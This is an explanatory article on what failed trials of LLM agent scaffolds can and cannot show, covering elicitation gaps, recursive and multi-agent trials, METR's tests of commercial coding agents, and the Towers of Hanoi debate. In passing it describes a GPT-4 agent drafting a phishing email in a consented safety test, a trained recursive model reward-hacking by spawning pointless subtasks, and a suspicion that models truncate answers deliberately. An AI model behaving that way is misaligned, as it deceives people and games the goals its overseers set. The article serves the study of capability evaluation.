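# Negative Results About LLM Agent Scaffolds: Failed Trials and Proofs of Impossibility

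## What is an agent scaffold, and what can "it cannot do this" mean?

An agent scaffold is the program around a large language model that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and controls what happens next. A model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops, but a scaffold lets it search the web, edit files, run code and keep working on a task for hundreds of steps. Researchers therefore test what models can do by running them in scaffolds, and when every scaffold they try fails at a task, they tend to conclude that the model cannot do it. "Cannot" may mean anything from "our runs failed" to "a proof rules it out", and failed runs are far from enough to show that a task is impossible.

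Many authors say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run, such as the prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that the running program keeps rebuilding those prompts and tool lists, so the distinction does not hold in practice. Readers can treat the two words as synonyms.

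### How a model becomes an agent

The simplest scaffold is a single loop, which researchers usually call ReAct, after a paper that interleaved reasoning and action. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a version built at METR, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its reasoning, then names an action, such as a command that prints a file. The scaffold parses that text, runs the command on a virtual machine, and appends the action and its result to the prompt. The model picks its next action using the longer prompt, and the loop repeats until the model returns an answer or the run ends without one.

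In such a loop, the model has only its prompt to work from. The text a model can attend to at one time is called its context, and its length is limited. When the context reached that limit, one of METR's 2023 scaffolds dropped the oldest actions. The scaffold documented in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length after every tool result and compacts the history once it passes a threshold. In most systems, compacting means replacing the history with a summary. Scaffolds can also store notes in files outside the context and read them back later, which developers call memory. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four essential parts: a loop, tools, some management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a limit or an automatic check. The paper treats the use of several cooperating agents as optional.

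Developers add more roles by prompting the same model in different ways. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares the single loop with two such designs. One has a planner that splits the task, an actor that carries out the pieces with tools, and a critic (Starace's word is "rater") that either accepts the progress or sends it back for revision. In the other, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then executes it from a fresh prompt that includes the plan. When the roles have separate contexts and exchange messages, people call them separate agents, although a single model may play all of them.

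In recursive decomposition, the model decides how to split a task into subtasks, gives each to a fresh copy of itself, and combines the answers. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces this to two operations, call and return. A call pauses the parent and starts a child whose entire prompt is the subtask. A return deletes the child's working and appends only its answer to the parent's text. Children can make calls of their own, so the total work can grow very long while each context stays short. The drawback is that a child has only the information its parent wrote into the subtask, and the parent never sees how the child reached its answer.

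Hopes for such systems were high in the spring of 2023, when Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI. Both were loops around OpenAI's GPT-4, and anyone could download them. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima had started from the idea of a self-running company, and warned that the loops could quickly run up large bills. Some people expected scaffolds to lead rapidly to general intelligence, but this had not happened by the time AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, reviewed those expectations.

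### A recursive run, call by call

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes several runs of a recursive scaffold in detail. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. The parent model writes code to look at parts of the input and to call child models on the parts it chooses. In one run, the input was 1,000 documents totaling about 8.3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), far more than the parent, GPT-5, can read at once. The question was who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew with fish in it.

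1. The parent wrote code to search the documents for keywords, among them the names of stews and towns that it guessed the question might mean. A snippet from one document looked promising.
2. It called a child on that text. The child returned a name, Maria Dalmacio.
3. It made two more calls as a check. One child reread the article and returned the year, a yes to the thirteenth anniversary, the title of the pageant and the winner's full name. Another removed the middle name.
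4. The parent returned "Maria Dalmacio", which was correct. The whole run cost about 8 cents.

Nothing went wrong here, but several steps could have failed. The search depended on GPT-5's guess about the stew. If that guess had been worse, no child would have seen the right document, and later work, however careful, could not have fixed that.

An agent can also fail because of how it words a call. In METR's 2023 trial, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a consenting volunteer's Harvard login with a phishing email. It delegated the background research without mentioning Harvard, received information about a different person with the same name, and based its email on that.

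Errors can also occur after every child has answered. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder, an open model, several hundred questions from numbered users and asked for every pair of users whose questions met a certain condition. Children sorted the questions into categories and the parent's code assembled the pairs, so an answer was stored in a variable by the end of the first step. The parent tried to submit it, but the submission failed. It then checked the list, rebuilt it several times with new calls, and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the causes were a prompt they had not tuned for this model and the model's lack of training in recursive work. This run counts as a failure in a table of results, though a small change to the scaffold might well have fixed it.

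### Elicitation

This kind of rescue work is called elicitation, which means anything people do after training to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what better elicitation would achieve.

A scaffold can greatly change a model's score. On a benchmark of pair-listing questions like the one above, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 76 as the parent model in a recursive scaffold up to three levels deep. Most differences are smaller. Gertler and colleagues cite a result from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in which GPT-4o solved 6.7 percent of the hard tasks with AutoGPT and 21.5 percent with a scaffold written for the benchmark. Starace found that one model's accuracy on general-assistant tasks varied by as much as 28 percentage points across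 three scaffolds.

Testers also can't assume that an idea that helps in one setup will help in another. Zhang and colleagues wrote hints on how to break up long reasoning problems. In a recursive scaffold, the hints raised GPT-5.2's score from 50.6 to 65.6 percent. Without the scaffold, a similar set of hints lowered the same model's score from 38.7 to 28.6 percent, so someone who had tested them only on the bare model would have rejected them.

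Nobody can calculate the elicitation gap from a single test, because one of the two performances it compares has not been measured. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, therefore treats a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation as only a claim about a testing configuration.

### Success as a probability

Let p(model, scaffold, budget, task) be the probability that one run of the model, in the scaffold and within the budget, completes the task. Two runs of the same set-up can end differently because models normally draw their words at random from a distribution. The budget is the resources allowed for a run. Testers usually count it in tokens, with child agents' tokens added to the parent's, and sometimes in attempts, money or time.

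For a fixed model, budget and task, a single success shows that some scaffold works, in the sense that p is above zero for the scaffold that produced it, provided the grader was sound and the answer had not leaked. Showing that the scaffold works reliably takes more runs. The claim that no scaffold works covers every program that anyone could write around the model, and a trial tests only a handful of them.

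Taken literally, the negative claim is also nearly always false, for two rather dull reasons. A model that samples its words gives almost any text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. And among all possible programs are some that contain the solution and print it without consulting the model at all. A claim worth arguing about has to name a threshold q and a class of scaffolds S, and to hold that

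p(model, s, budget, task) < q for every scaffold s in S.

The class of scaffolds must exclude programs that supply the answer themselves. How much help counts as supplying the answer is partly a matter of judgement. The hints for GPT-5.2, for example, already contained a good deal of human strategy.

Testers mostly accept the asymmetry, at least in their caveats. Kinniment and colleagues ran four agents on 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest, but still wrote that their evaluations "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used one ReAct-style scaffold throughout, presents its results as a lower bound on what more computation at run time can achieve. This is a problem for safety because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, protective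 measures then have to go beyond the capabilities that testers have demonstrated, and nobody can be certain how far.

### Four grades of negative claim

Suppose a team builds a recursive loop around one model and runs it 5 times on each of 12 tasks, stopping any run that reaches 2 million tokens. All 60 runs fail. The team might make four grades of claim about this result, each harder to support than the one before.

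A trial report states that the scaffolds tested failed in the runs made: "Our recursive loop completed none of the 12 tasks in 5 runs each, at 2 million tokens a run." It needs honest records, a grader that would have recognised a success, and enough detail for others to repeat the trial. Zhang and colleagues' appendix of things that did not work is a trial report in this sense. One entry records that small models such as Qwen3-8B struggled in the recursive scaffold because they lacked coding ability. Fine-tuning on 1,000 recorded runs then raised Qwen3-8B's scores in the scaffold by a median of 28 percent, but the entry remains true because it described only the earlier runs.

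A bounded claim states, with a given level of confidence, that a scaffold's success rate is below a given figure for a particular model, task set and budget. For example, a team might write, "With 95 percent confidence, this loop succeeds in fewer than a quarter of runs at 2 million tokens, on tasks from the pool from which we drew these 12 at random." The support is statistical and depends on how the team chose the tasks and how many runs it made. The claim doesn't cover other scaffolds.

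A class claim holds that untested scaffolds of a described kind would also fail: "No recursive scaffold that a skilled team could build around this model in three months, without writing the solutions into it, would complete even one of these tasks in half its runs at 2 million tokens." Evidence and argument can support a class claim but not prove it. The team would want serious attempts with several different designs, and a diagnosis of the failures that plausibly applies to designs it did not try. It would also need some reason to think its own effort was at least as good as that of the skilled teams the claim covers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* turns this last requirement into a method, using testers who are at least as capable as the people who will later use the model. It concedes that a developer probably cannot find testers who match the whole machine-learning research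 community.

An impossibility theorem is a proven statement that no system in a precisely defined class can do a defined task within defined resources. For example, Yang and colleagues proved, roughly, that no system that does all its work in a single context can solve a problem that needs more memory than the context holds. Failed runs cannot prove such a theorem. To apply a theorem to the team's 12 tasks, someone must show that both the tasks and the team's loop fit its definitions. Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the loop, because the loop spreads its work over many contexts.

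## What have controlled trials of recursive and multi-agent scaffolds found?

A controlled trial of a scaffold holds the model and the tasks fixed and changes the program around them. In 2025 and 2026, several trials found that elaborate scaffolds did no better than a simple one, while others found that recursive scaffolds solved tasks on which a single loop failed every time. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the testers held equal, how hard the tasks were, and how well the model could delegate.

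### Single agents and teams on equal budgets

A team of agents usually makes many more model calls than a single agent, so it may score higher simply because it does more computation. Tran and Kiela tried to remove this advantage in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026). They gave every system the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen3-30B, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all without tools. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets in which each answer depends on a chain of facts.

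The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while five multi-agent designs had to divide it. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers take them in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer. A parallel version hands out subtasks that do not depend on each other. The other three designs send the full question to specialists (such as a fact extractor and a skeptic), to two debaters who criticise each other's answers, or to independent solvers whose answers go to a judge.

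The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the systems, averaged over the eight pairings of model and question set.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Specialists | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
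| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

According to Tran and Kiela, no system had room for useful reasoning at 100 tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but at 10,000 its lead over debate and the specialists was under one point. The single agent did not lead in every individual test. With 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.0 percent of the MuSiQue questions using debate and 41.9 percent alone, or 45.5 percent alone with a prompt that encouraged longer thinking.

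Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team passes along. The team produces M from C, so M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This result is called the data processing inequality. The lowest possible error rate given C is also no higher than the lowest given M, because anyone who has C could generate M from it and then apply the rule the team's last agent uses.

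This theorem applies to a perfect reader of C, which no current model is. A real model can get more out of the same text by working on it for longer, and passing messages between agents is one way to do that extra work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, therefore points out that a theorem of this kind does not settle whether debate or repeated sampling is better when both use the same number of tokens, a question only experiments can answer.

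*PACE* also audits nine earlier comparisons, one of which shows why equal budgets matter. Choi and colleagues had measured 67.0 percent accuracy for a single run and 71.5 percent for a debate among five copies of the model. A majority vote over the five copies' answers from before the debate scored 74.7 percent, so the whole gain came from having five answers, and the debate then lost some of it. Five of the nine studies compared multi-agent systems with both a single run and several independent samples. In those five, 123 multi-agent results beat the single run, but 53 of the 123 did not beat the independent samples. The share may differ in the wider literature, since six of the nine studies were themselves skeptical audits.

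A comparison between a team and a single agent can be informative even if their token budgets differ, depending on which used more. If the single agent does as well with no more tokens, the team's design brought no gain over the best use of those tokens. To show that the design improved on a particular single agent, the test must give that agent at least as many tokens as the team. Tran and Kiela's result is fairly safe by this rule, because the single agent used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams did under the same cap. The accounting for Gemini is only approximate, however, because Tran and Kiela could set a budget but not verify how many tokens the model used, and Gemini displayed more thinking text over several calls than in one.

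### Where teams could still win

Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up when a single agent could no longer use its context well. They tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue at 1,000 thinking tokens by replacing some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 percent, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70 percent. Masking tokens gave a similar crossover, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not. Teams therefore seem to help most when misleading text is mixed with useful text.

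Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three other conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, an outside checker such as a test suite accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones, or the team combines different models whose mistakes overlap less than those of identical copies.

Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee a gain. In one task in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate the answer to a question. Each copy sees four shared facts that favour a wrong answer and two of six private facts that favour the right one. A single copy that saw all the facts answered 92.5 percent of items correctly, while the five debating copies reached 18.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The group had the information it needed, but this rather weak model failed to pass it on. Every agent stated all of its private facts in only 6 percent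 of the items.

Some studies with matched budgets do favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared repeated sampling, self-revision, debate and a layered design called mixture-of-agents at equal compute. With each method at its best settings, the multi-agent methods were more efficient, and mixture-of-agents was the most efficient of all. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reviews theoretical and practical results on both sides, including MAKER's error-free million-step run and a proof that a team's relative advantage grows with the depth of the task. According to this review, the positive results rest on different assumptions about information, context, communication and compute. Tran and Kiela's finding is therefore best read as a result about answering text questions of moderate length with a context the model can handle.

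### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually uses two fairly simple scaffolds, the ReAct loop and Triframe, which has an advisor, several actors that propose next steps, and several raters that choose among them. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex, so readers sometimes suspect that METR's figures are too low.

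In February 2026 METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. To see how much the results depended on chance, it used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results at random and recalculates the outcome. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

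METR also checked whether the commercial scaffolds had failed unfairly. A staff member read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffold. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of an extra space or line break, and METR rescored those runs. METR searched for cheating with an automated scan, followed by human review.

Token limits could also have affected the results. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, in every scaffold. When METR plotted scores against tokens used, the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR reran that combination with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the results, at least for Claude Code.

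Other explanations remain possible. METR describes its versions of the two products as "still rough around the edges" and thinks that a prompt telling the agents not to give up early could have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI tuned for Codex, might also have done better than GPT-5, although METR doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon. Both products normally work with a user, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though these runs had no user.

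These results do not show that the scaffolds perform equally. The 14.5 percent figure suggests that Codex is worse, since Triframe did at least as well in about six redraws out of seven, but this falls short of the usual standard of evidence. The 50.7 percent figure does not indicate which scaffold is better. The scaffolds might be nearly identical, or the data might be too noisy to reveal even a large difference. The percentage cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how often one scaffold came out ahead and ignores by how much.

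To support a claim of "no important difference", testers must say how large a difference would matter and show that the plausible range lies within that limit. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this for three coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On 445 programming tasks, averaged over four models, Claude Code solved 0.2 percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.9 points fewer to 1.2 points more. So they could rule out an average difference of more than 2 points in either direction. They also calculated that a trial with only 45 tasks would miss a real difference of about 12 points about half the time.

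### Forty times the tokens for similar scores

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, measured both the cost and the success rate of scaffolds. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with a limit of 15 minutes per task.

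With Qwen, Goose solved 48 percent of the tasks and the other two solved 50 percent each. With MiniMax, Goose solved 38 percent and the others 46 percent. That 8-point gap was the largest in the study, with a 95 percent interval of 0 to 18 points. Token use per solved task differed much more. Vats and Golev calculated it by dividing all the tokens a combination used, including those used on failures, by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. The ratio was nearly the same with MiniMax.

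The factor of 40 probably overstates the difference in computation. The scaffolds report tokens in different ways, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. Goose's total for Qwen is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a loop that normally resends its growing history to the model every turn. If Goose doesn't count some of that repeated text, the true ratio is smaller. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens at the model vendor's prices, and found that the most expensive scaffold cost anywhere from under 10 percent more than the cheapest to 3 or 4 times as much, depending on the model.

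The scaffolds also failed in different ways, despite their similar overall scores. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or hit a time or turn limit, which accounted for about four in ten of its failures. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69 percent of the time and the other two scaffolds 38 percent. Each scaffold had only 16 runs on these tasks, so the gap may be partly luck, but a trial with mostly such tasks would have produced a clear winner.

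Liu and Han suggest comparing all such gaps with the differences between repeated runs of the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks in their study, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median 13 percent of tasks, and so did repeating a run with nothing changed. They still found real effects for particular models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The lower score was associated with replies cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue, so a tester who knew only the score might have blamed the model.

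### When splitting a task pays off

The trials so far mostly used tasks that a single agent could often manage. Recursion is most likely to help on tasks that are too long or intricate for a single agent. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) measured where this advantage begins. Its scaffold splits a problem recursively and lets one part use the answer to another.

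They tested it with Llama 3 70B on word lists of increasing length. In one task, the model had to take a given letter from each word and join the letters. The baseline reasoned step by step several times and chose its most consistent answer, which gave it a similar amount of computation. Splitting the task brought no benefit on short lists. It began to outperform the baseline somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the prompts contained examples of the task, and between 10 and 20 words when they contained only examples of other tasks. In a second task, which required replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, splitting began to outperform the baseline between 5 and 7 words.

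A simple model explains why there should be a crossover. Let d be the chance that the model splits a problem correctly, m the chance that it merges the answers correctly, and a₁ to a_w the chances that it solves each of the w parts. If every step has to go right, recursion succeeds with probability

d × m × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_w.

Suppose splitting the problem (d) and merging the answers (m) each succeed with probability 0.95, and there are four parts, each solved with probability 0.97. Recursion then succeeds about 80 percent of the time, which is worse than solving the problem directly if the model can do that 90 percent of the time, but better if it can do so only half the time. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use this formula to prove two necessary conditions for recursion to help. Splitting and merging together must be more reliable than solving the problem directly (d × m must exceed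 the direct success rate), and each part must be easier than the whole.

The formula is somewhat pessimistic because the scaffold can sometimes correct a wrong partial answer while merging. The tasks are also artificial, and a few lines of code would solve them. Still, the results of such trials can depend on list length, since a trial would have shown no benefit from recursion on lists of five words but a benefit on lists of 90.

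### How much depth a trial allows

*RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReCAP, a recursive scaffold for tasks that need many actions. The model writes a full list of subtasks, works on the first one, and revises the rest based on the result. If the first subtask is too big for a single action, the model breaks it down in the same way. All levels share one context instead of each getting a new one, and the scaffold adds the parent task's remaining plan to the context again whenever a subtask ends.

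The ReCAP paper tested its scaffold mainly with GPT-4o in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen whose recipes take between 10 and 82 steps. In the simpler mode, ReCAP completed 70 percent of runs and the ReAct loop completed 38 percent. In the harder mode, where cooking takes time and the agent should do other work meanwhile, the figures were 53 and 24 percent. On short fact-checking tasks, both scored 63.5 percent.

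Failures in several scaffolds can lead a team to conclude wrongly that a model cannot do a task. On the eighth recipe in the simpler mode, GPT-4o succeeded in 6 of 10 runs with ReCAP but failed all 50 runs with five other scaffolds (ten runs each), under the same step limit. Some of the five were very basic, but they included ReAct and another hierarchical design.

The comparison did not hold token use equal, so extra computation may account for some of the gain. On a set of household tasks, ReCAP raised success from ReAct's 84 percent to 91 percent but cost about three times as much ($118 against $38). It is unclear whether more tokens would have helped ReAct on the kitchen tasks, where it often kept stacking and unstacking the same items on a blocked cutting board.

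Zhang, Chen and colleagues then limited how many levels of subtasks ReCAP could use on one recipe, a lettuce and tomato cheeseburger that takes at least 23 steps.

| Maximum depth | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0% |
| 3 levels | 10% |
| 4 levels | 60% |
| 5 levels | 70% |
| No added limit | 80% |

With too few levels, the model had to choose actions while its subtasks were still vague. The test used a single recipe, and the differences among the last three rows could easily be chance, but the jump between three levels and four is much less likely to be. GPT-4o was able to complete this recipe with ReAct, which has no levels, in 6 of 10 runs in the main experiment, so the zero at two levels came from the restricted scaffold. Anyone who had tested recursion only up to two levels would have concluded that it fails here.

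However, deeper recursion can make results worse. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the recursive scaffold of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, in which child models do get fresh contexts. One level of child calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0 to 42.1 percent on OOLONG, a test of gathering information from long texts. With a second level, the models made endless further calls and returned answers in the wrong format or with invented content. On a simple search task, accuracy fell from 100 to 70 percent, and the time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but such a large increase in running time is unlikely to be noise.

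### Training a model to delegate

Nobody had trained Wang's models to work in a deep recursive scaffold. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, did train models for it, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Every copy of the model in the tree earns a reward for its own task, and it can also earn a bonus for delegating well:

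reward = own success + λ × (average success of its direct children)

The number λ sets the size of the bonus. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead of the average, the model learned to launch many children on easy, pointless subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

Their most controlled test was a crafting game in which some items require long chains of intermediate items. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to work alone and another to delegate, both on medium-difficulty tasks only. On the hard tasks, the lone agent succeeded 20 percent of the time and the recursive one 88 percent, although the lone agent's context was large enough for every task. When the lone agent had 25 tries at each hard task and any success counted, its score rose to 48 percent. On the hard tasks that both could solve, the recursive agent used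 about 1.2 million tokens and the lone agent about 8.6 million, because the lone agent had to reread an ever longer history.

Another test used long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The recursive agent scored 0.320 on average in about 60 steps. The single agent scored 0.291 in 197 steps, with 25 attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best one. This baseline is demanding because no real user has a perfect judge.

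Counting steps understates how much computation the recursive agent used, however. On questions where both agents scored above zero, a recursive run used about 325,000 tokens and a single-agent run about 15,000. Twenty-five single-agent runs would therefore use roughly 380,000 tokens, not much more than one recursive run. The single agent had also trained with a context too short to hold the transcripts, and it had learned to search them for keywords instead of reading them. So the experiment shows that trained recursion beats repeated attempts by that particular agent when both use a similar number of tokens, but not how a single agent trained with a longer context would have done.

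Gandhi and colleagues also put the model that had trained alone into a ready-made team workflow, in which workers read the transcript in pieces and pass summaries along. It scored 0.203, barely above the 0.187 it got from a single attempt on its own. Testing only this combination would have suggested that dividing up the transcript hardly helps, even though a model of the same size that had learned to delegate scored 0.320. The two systems differed in both workflow and training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each. ReCAP's results with an ordinary GPT-4o show that special training is not always necessary. On an easy email-search task, where the answer was in a single message, the trained recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up level with the single agent.

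## How have earlier reports of failure held up?

Later successes with a different scaffold or a newer model have cast doubt on several well-known reports that language models cannot do some task. These cases help show which parts of a negative finding hold up and which go too far. They don't show how often negative findings fail, since the reports are still discussed largely because of the later success. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list failure reports without knowing how they turned out, retry every task, and count the successes. The total matters because three reversals would be alarming among 10 reports but not among 1,000.

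### The collapse on Towers of Hanoi

The most famous case is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

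The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The scaffold was minimal, with one prompt, no tools, and one reply that had to contain the full list of moves. A simulator then replayed the list, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

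On Towers of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. On River Crossing, most models collapsed at three pairs, although the solution has only 11 moves. Two further results suggested that the length of the answers did not fully explain the failures. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, with most of their token allowance unused. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same size. The team concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *Hallucination Stations*, a theoretical argument about the limits of language models, cites the result.

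### Were the puzzles and the scoring fair?

The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle that has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such cases, so models scored zero on puzzles that nobody could solve. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from a revised version of their paper, but noted that this hardly affects their finding, since the models were already failing at three pairs.

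Lawsen's second objection was that long solutions don't fit in the reply. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000. Failures at 13 disks or more are therefore no evidence about reasoning, and the revised paper stops at 12. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose, citing a reply in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". Deliberate shortening may explain some failures but not wrong moves, and in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

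Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, pointed out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that Apple reported averages without confidence intervals. The complaint is fair. For example, 25 attempts cannot produce a share of 18.2 percent. The team probably discarded replies in the wrong format, and readers need to know how many attempts remained.

Khan and colleagues also wanted a baseline for accumulated error. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of getting all m moves right is pᵐ. Even at 99.99 percent accuracy per move, it would complete the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk puzzle only 44 percent of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a collapse.

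However, a constant error rate per move fits Apple's data badly, and the model's rate must have risen as the puzzle grew. A model that typically makes its first mistake around move 45 gets about one move in 45 wrong. At that rate it would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode solved that puzzle almost every time. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100).

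Other critics blamed the randomness in how models choose words, since one bad choice can spoil a long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. It then collapsed on Tower of Hanoi at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness was not the main cause.

### What happened when models could write code

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. The request is much easier than it sounds, because the program is a textbook exercise and probably appears many times in the training data. Writing the program shows that a model can state the procedure, whereas Apple tested whether a model could carry it out.

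Khan and colleagues first gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools. It solved only trivial cases, and in some chats it labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". They then let it run Python. It solved the puzzle for two to five actor-agent pairs, typically by writing a program that searches through the possible positions. For 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, where a full search would take too long, it wrote a plan that failed in simulation. It then switched to moving each actor together with their agent, checked the new plan and printed a correct solution.

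The 20-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests. A boat that holds four can repeatedly take two actor-agent pairs across and bring one pair back, which moves everyone in 37 crossings without ever leaving an actor with the wrong agent. Shojaee and colleagues say they left out the larger sizes for a similar reason, because the bigger boat changes the structure of the problem. GPT-4o also had Python but still failed at 20 pairs. It solved the small cases, then used a faulty rule for the large one and returned an invalid solution without detecting the error. All this evidence comes from a handful of published chats, so it shows that success is possible but not how often it happens.

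Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test, just as a teacher who sets an integral to do by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is reasonable if the test is meant to measure unaided reasoning. They also ask how a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. The o4-mini chats are evidence against this second reply, because in them a model that failed by hand wrote and debugged working code.

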